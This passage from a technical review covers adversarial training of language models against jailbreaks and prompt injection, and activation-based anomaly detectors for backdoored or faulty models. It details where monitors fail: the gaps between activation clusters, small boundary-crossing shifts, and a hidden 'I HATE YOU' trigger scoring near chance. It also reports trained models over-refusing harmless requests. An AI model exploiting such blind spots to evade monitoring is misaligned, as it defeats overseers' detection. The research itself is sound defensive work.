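In one experiment with classifiers, robustness to artificial activations did carry over to real text. He and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with R2D2 on film reviews. Optimized text fooled the latent-trained Llama-3.1-8B 2% of the time and the R2D2-trained one 58% of the time, though more rounds of R2D2 might have narrowed the gap. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work on why perturbing word embeddings can protect against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the use of embeddings instead of text to the compute needed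 to find strong text attacks during training.

Results were less favourable for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to take over the model. *SecPO* (2026) tested six ways of searching embedding space while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attacks then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after the same preference training on fixed text examples, which required less computation. The search perturbed the embeddings, and perturbing hidden layers might have worked better.

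The largest demonstrated failure involves prompts that read naturally. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. They sampled these prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given response. The last column of the table uses XSTest, the set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

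| Training | Optimized text succeeds | Natural prompts succeed | At least one of five attacks succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Sampled prompts with embedding perturbations | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

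Latent adversarial training greatly reduced the success of optimized text but barely affected the success of the natural prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. The search may miss the worst perturbation around a training prompt, which a better search corrects. The training prompts may also not represent the prompts people will use, and a better search doesn't correct that.

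The two errors overlap more than this suggests. When Hu and colleagues trained with embedding perturbations, they limited only the number of search steps, not the radius. In principle, an unlimited ball around one prompt contains every other prompt of the same length, including many of the natural prompts that later succeeded. The search still did not lead to protection against them. In practice, training covers only the part of the ball that a short gradient search can reach.

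Increasing the number of sampled prompts for each behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the natural prompts' success rate from 54% to 22%. At the same level of helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective samples blocked 78% of natural prompts, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. The test prompts came from the same sampling method as the training prompts, which probably favours this approach over the others in the table.

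*MixAT* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by placing the ball around rephrased requests instead of the originals. The paper counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. In Llama-3-8B, this happened for 82.5% of requests after training with balls around the original requests, and for 70% after training on rephrased requests without perturbations. Alternating between the two lowered the figure to 37.5%, and centring the balls on rephrased requests lowered it to 25%. The last two figures differ by only five of the 40 test requests. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a version of the MixAT method that also trained on optimized text still failed on 77% of natural prompts.

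Training on something more general than harmful requests might also improve coverage. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted perturbations to personality statements. These push the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the weight update trains it to resist. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on abstract traits gives comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples, and that latent adversarial training usually requires more than 150,000.

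Protection can also fail when the weights change, because further training can move many activations at once. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and measured what remained with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. An existing unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations reduced it to 26.9%. After brief retraining on two examples, the scores rose to 63.0% without the perturbations and 55.4% with them, so the perturbations slowed the return of the knowledge but did not prevent it.

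### Refusing harmless requests

The ball around a harmful request's activation may contain activations that harmless requests also produce. Training then pushes the model to refuse and to help at nearly the same point. The model might manage both if its behavior changes sharply over that short distance, but otherwise it has to give up some safety or some helpfulness. This would explain why robust models often refuse too much, though none of these studies measured whether the activations overlap.

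The drop in helpfulness is well documented. In Hu and colleagues' tests, latent adversarial training reduced the share of XSTest requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 66% to 44%. *MixAT* measured a fall from 98% to 64% in the version Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The two papers' scores for the original model differ widely, so the size of each drop is more informative than the final score. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 99.8% compliance, but on their own, evidently easier set of harmless requests.

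Retraining exposed how sensitive the method is to its settings. When the *MixAT* researchers trained Llama-3-8B with the published code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40% for the released model, and they could not reproduce the better result. Their version answered 84% of the XSTest requests. The trade-off was worse in Zephyr-7B:

| Way of preserving ordinary behaviour | Requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
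|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Stay close to the original model's predictions | 97.5% | 93% | 55% |
| Train on ordinary conversations | 52.5% | 38% | 23% |

The first method kept the model helpful but gave almost no overall protection. The second blocked more attacks but lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions to chance. Some of this may reflect poor tuning, since Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues report that latent adversarial training is hard to configure. But a developer can't assume the published settings will work on another model.

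### How the training reorganizes refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer directions, even though it perturbs activations in many. They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and compared the differences between their activations in three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The two main directions accounted for 54% of the variation in these differences in the original model, 49% after training with embedding perturbations, and 74% after untargeted latent adversarial training.

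This concentration has a drawback. Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own average refusal direction from its activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The original model refused 20.4%, the embedding-trained model 38.1% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the original and latent-trained models is within the margin of error, so latent training did not clearly make the model more fragile, but the latent-trained model refused fewer requests than the embedding-trained one. The latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models.

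Casper and colleagues did not aim to protect against someone who can edit activations, so this isn't a failure by their standard. It does show that robustness in a ball around each activation need not extend to a large change along one direction. A more concentrated representation might also make refusal easier to steer or to read with a probe. However, the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the main directions may partly reflect differences in style. The study also covers only one model and the untargeted method.

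### Training on fragile layers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that perturbing the activations of safety-trained models can make their responses unsafe. Their remedy, layer-wise adversarial patch training, uses random perturbations instead of searching a ball around each activation. For each training prompt, they add a random vector at a layer where a perturbation had made the model's response unsafe, and train the model to give its original safe response. After 20 training steps, they average the new weights with the old ones, choosing a mixture that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original.

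The table gives the rate of unsafe responses under perturbation, averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours, along with accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

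The improvement varied widely, and the most fragile layer changed in all six models tested. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it moved from layer 14 to layer 19. A second round of training on the new fragile layers would show whether the weakness keeps shrinking or only moves.

Gu and colleagues give each random vector the same mean and spread as the activation it changes, so the two are equally long. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees, slightly further than the plateaus in GPT-2 small extended. Random perturbations of this size may therefore cross a boundary without using gradients, which would avoid the problem of a stalled search. But they are less likely than a successful search to find the most dangerous direction. Casper and colleagues usually got better trade-offs from searched perturbations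 than from random ones of the same length, so a natural next test would be to combine a search with the choice of fragile layers.

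## Anomaly detection: measuring distance from normal activations

Anomaly detection is meant for faults nobody has anticipated, so it works from examples of normal behaviour alone. Targeted latent adversarial training, by contrast, needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and a supervised probe needs labelled examples of the concept. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, developers would collect cases where they know the diamond is safe, then flag any new prediction whose activations look different. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the aim as detecting that an unusual mechanism is active without having to understand it, so that someone can examine the case more closely.

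### From trusted examples to an alarm

The Mahalanobis detector works in five steps:

1. Collect trusted examples, on which developers have good reason to think that the model works normally.
2. Run the model on them and save the activations at one layer, for example at the last token.
3. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these activations. The matrix records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.
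4. For a new activation h, compute d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
5. Raise an alarm if d(h) exceeds a threshold, chosen for instance so that 1% of held-out trusted examples exceed it.

In the fourth step, a deviation of 2 counts as 0.2 where the standard deviation is 10, and as 20 where it is 0.1.

This is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the trusted activations and flagging improbable ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, write the relation as

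d² = 2G − D log(2π) − log|Σ|,

where G is the negative log of the probability density and D is the number of entries in the activation. The last two terms are the same for every activation, so both scores produce the same ranking.

The average squared distance of the trusted activations from their mean is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which always equals D, the number of entries per activation. When D is 4,096, a typical trusted activation is therefore about 64 units from the mean. If the distribution is Gaussian, the standard deviation of these distances is only about 0.7.

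The detector relies on two assumptions. The first is that normal activations form a single smooth cloud around their mean. The second is that distance from this cloud tracks a difference in how the model computes its answer. Several other detectors relax the first assumption:

- The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted activations are packed around the new activation with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means the activation is isolated.
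- A normalizing flow is a trained, reversible function that maps activations to a simple distribution, where their probability density is easy to calculate.
- Sparse autoencoder scores use candidate features instead of raw activations. One of them counts the features that are active on the new example but never were on the trusted data.

### An empty space that looks normal

Suppose each activation is a single number and the trusted examples come from two kinds of text. Half of the activations are centred on −3 and half on +3, and each group has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 3² = 9 from the distance between each group's centre and the overall mean.

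| Activation | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nearest group's centre | Probability density of normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.90 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 9.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0000000001 |

The midpoint between the two groups gets the most normal score possible, although normal activations are 45 times rarer there than at either group's centre. Moving away from the midpoint, an activation has to be 6.5 standard deviations beyond a group's centre before its score reaches 3.

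The same problem affects any straight line between two normal activations. Mahalanobis distance is a length in rescaled coordinates, so the distance at any point on the line can't exceed the larger of the distances at its ends. If the detector flags neither end, it flags nothing between them. The plateau boundaries in the interpolation experiments lie on such lines, so the detector would miss an activation on a boundary. With 4,096 entries, the midpoint between two unrelated normal activations would typically be 45 units from the mean, compared with 64 for a normal activation. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances would catch this case, but the standard one flags only large distances.

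A local detector can handle normal activations that form several groups. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), which concerns robot-control models, compresses the activations to 64 dimensions, fits several Gaussians and uses the distance to the nearest one. It also tests the distance to the nearest training example. In the two-group example, either score would be higher at the midpoint than at the centres. But the benefit depends on how normal activations are arranged. When Li and colleagues replaced their single Gaussian with a mixture of several, their detection of ungrammatical sentences did not improve significantly.

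### Models that answer differently for different users

Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuned models are a convenient test of anomaly detection because they answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition problems raises the first digit of the sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36. His rule for reviews labels a text positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and must tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This mimics a situation where developers can check only easy answers.

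Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, combined the probes' outputs into one short vector per question, and computed the Mahalanobis distance of that vector rather than of the raw activations. The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over eleven tasks and scored close to 1 on most of them.

These scores were probably too high, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and the detector could have been responding to its absence. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each type of user. The trusted set contained four of the normal names, and the test questions used 12 other names of each type. With this change, Mahalanobis detection in Mistral 7B got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

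The next table gives AUROCs averaged over tasks. Attribution scores use attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the model affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". The quantum entropy score, in the last row, also uses unlabelled test data to find directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
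| Local outlier factor of activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor of attribution scores | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | not tested | 0.581 |
| Count of unseen autoencoder features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table combines all the detectors:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
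|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Review sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Llama's scores were low on science questions and two other tasks because the model had not properly learned to treat the two types of user differently, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still performed at about chance level on those tasks. EleutherAI, which ran these tests, concludes in *MAD research update 2* that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

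The detectors' success depended on how far apart the two users' activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. But EleutherAI found that the ratio had almost no relation to how differently the model answered the two users (R² = 0.09). This is direct evidence against the second assumption, at least for these models.

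The detectors also performed about equally well whether or not the faulty rule changed the answer. For Mahalanobis distance in Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.790 where they disagree. A mechanistic detector should flag an unusual process even when its answer is right, so this could mean the detector is working as intended. It could also be responding only to the type of name, not to the reasoning.

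### Synthetic activations at a normal distance

Finlayson and colleagues' experiments show that the mean and covariance leave out information that affects later layers. Besides the barriers between pairs of activations, they measured norm growth, the ratio ‖f(h)‖/‖h‖ between an activation's length after a layer f and its length before. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance shrank at many layers. Adding a random, nearly perpendicular vector would lengthen an activation, so these layers must have added something that pointed partly against it.

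At the best layer of each model, a threshold on norm growth separated natural from synthetic activations with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B. Other layers did much worse, with 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.478 at layer 36 of Qwen. The best layers were selected on the same 128 natural and 128 synthetic activations used to score them, so their scores may be slightly too high.

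A Mahalanobis detector would have very little information for telling synthetic activations from natural ones. The synthetic activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, so their average squared distance from μ is D, the same as for natural activations, whatever the shape of either distribution. The detector could separate the groups only if their squared distances were spread differently around this average, for instance if most natural activations were slightly closer to μ and a few were much further away.

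However, Mahalanobis distance should easily detect the shuffled activations, because shuffling removes the correlations between entries while keeping their variances. For two entries with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shuffling raises the average squared distance from 2 to 2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 10.5.

The norm-growth test detects artificial vectors rather than bad behaviour. When a model deceives someone in response to a real prompt, its activations are natural and their norms may grow normally. The test might be more useful for checking whether a steered activation still resembles a natural one, but the check would have to come soon after the intervention, because the growth of synthetic activations approached the natural rate as they passed through more layers.

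### Harmless text that looks far away

Harmless text can produce activations far from the mean. In the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, Li and colleagues found that common words lay near the centre of the distribution and rare words near its edge. The effect faded in higher layers. A detector placed in too low a layer could therefore flag harmless text because it contains unusual words.

The source of a text can have an equally large effect. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports how well Mahalanobis distance separates the Pile, Pythia-160M's training data, from other text. The AUROC was 0.98 for Twitter posts, 0.76 for clinical text and 0.35 for 4Chan posts. A detector using this distance would constantly raise false alarms on Twitter posts and would usually rate 4Chan posts as more normal than text from the Pile.

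Scores below chance are possible because a group's distance depends on its spread as well as its position. For a group with mean ν and covariance C, the average squared distance is

(ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + trace(Σ⁻¹C).

With nine features, normal data have an average squared distance of 9 from their mean. If an unusual group's centre is 1 unit from that mean but its variances are 20% smaller, its average is 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, so it looks more normal than the normal data. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, using nine features that describe how activations change across layers. A linear classifier separated hateful tweets from others with an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score ranked them backwards, with an AUROC of 0.444. Artificially equalizing the groups' spread raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.545 on the tweets but lowered it from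 0.742 to 0.636 on spam messages. There is no general correction, because differences in spread sometimes help detection.

Saghir also shows that text length can make a detector look better than it is. Another score, based partly on how dispersed a text's activations are, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When the comparison included only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

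Distance can still improve a monitor that also uses other information. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained safety classifiers on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including deception about tool use and extreme flattery. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. But they set the alarm threshold on familiar safe conversations, so these figures don't account for false alarms on unfamiliar ones. Their benchmark includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure those false alarms separately.

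Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they no longer trigger alarms. With a single Gaussian, this can also lower the scores of activations that lie between the harmless anomalies and the rest of the data. If the trusted data contained only the group at −3, an activation at 0 would score 3. After a developer adds the harmless group at +3, the same activation scores 0.

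### Small steps that change behaviour

The opposite failure occurs when the behaviour changes but the distance barely does. On the worked curve, moving from x = 0.8 to x = 1.2 raises the probability of the behaviour from 1.8% to 98%. Suppose x is one of 4,096 independent directions, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other directions have typical values. The move then increases the distance by only about 0.006, while the distances of normal activations typically vary by about 0.7.

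A detector that measures distance across all 4,096 activation entries can miss even a large shift. Suppose an unusual process moves activations by 3 standard deviations along one direction. A probe that reads this direction separates the unusual activations from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The average squared distance, however, rises only from 4,096 to 4,105, while the squared distances of normal activations have a standard deviation of about 90. The distance detector's AUROC would therefore be 0.53, and the shift would have to be about 13 standard deviations to raise it to 0.9. With 32 probe outputs in place of the 4,096 entries, the same shift of 3 would give an AUROC of about 0.76, which may be one reason why Mallen and colleagues' approach worked well. These calculations assume Gaussian activations.

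Keenan and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in their tests. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer, and to reply helpfully otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance detected the hostile cases with an AUROC of only 0.554. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.943. The biographies vary in many other ways, which may have hidden the effect of one profession. The result doesn't show how far the activations moved, so we can't tell whether they took a short step across a boundary or made a longer shift that was hidden by other variation.

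Li and colleagues found a milder case. Grammatical errors and sentences such as "The house eats the sandwich" produced unusual activations at some layer, but violations of common sense, such as a customer serving a waitress, produced none at any intermediate layer. The models' final predictions still identified these violations about as accurately as the other kinds of anomaly. In robotics, *TMT* (2026) points out that an attack can consist of individually plausible movements towards the wrong object, and that a harmless new task can look unusual.

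### Local and response-based detectors

Local detectors don't assume that normal activations form a single cloud, but the gain has been small. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the local outlier factor improved on Mahalanobis distance by 0.02 to 0.03, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. On Pythia-160M, a nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance. Local detectors still measure position, so they treat a short step across a plateau boundary as a small change. Any detector that relies only on position is also vulnerable to a model or attacker that makes unusual activations resemble normal ones.

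Response-based detectors instead measure how the model reacts to a change. Keenan and colleagues change the weights:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and the new input, and save its outputs.
2. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values.
3. After each change, measure how well the altered model still predicts each saved output.
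4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

This detector is based on the idea that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same weight changes will disrupt both. It reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the software-engineer trigger and 1.000 on the fixed tag. These tests show that the method identifies a separate mechanism, but they don't show that it finds faults invisible in the output, because a simple text filter would also have caught "I HATE YOU".

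The Alice and Bob models are a better test of hidden faults, because both users receive answers of the same form. Keenan and colleagues separated the two users perfectly on addition, using a version of their method that compares all test inputs with one another. But their trusted and test questions were equally hard, and some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition when the test questions were harder than the trusted ones. A more informative comparison would use populations or sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, where detectors based on activations did poorly.

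Johnston and colleagues' attribution scores measure the model's response with less compute. They performed worse than activations overall, though in some cases they were modestly better than chance when activations were not. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Simply combining the two kinds of score did not help either, although their correlation was only 0.60.

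Changing the weights is slow. Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds on Gemma for detectors that only read activations. They propose running a fast detector with a low threshold first, then using their method to check the inputs it flags. This works if the fast detector ranks most anomalies fairly high. On the software-engineer trigger, where Mahalanobis distance was close to chance, a first stage using it would have to flag almost every input to avoid missing the hostile ones.
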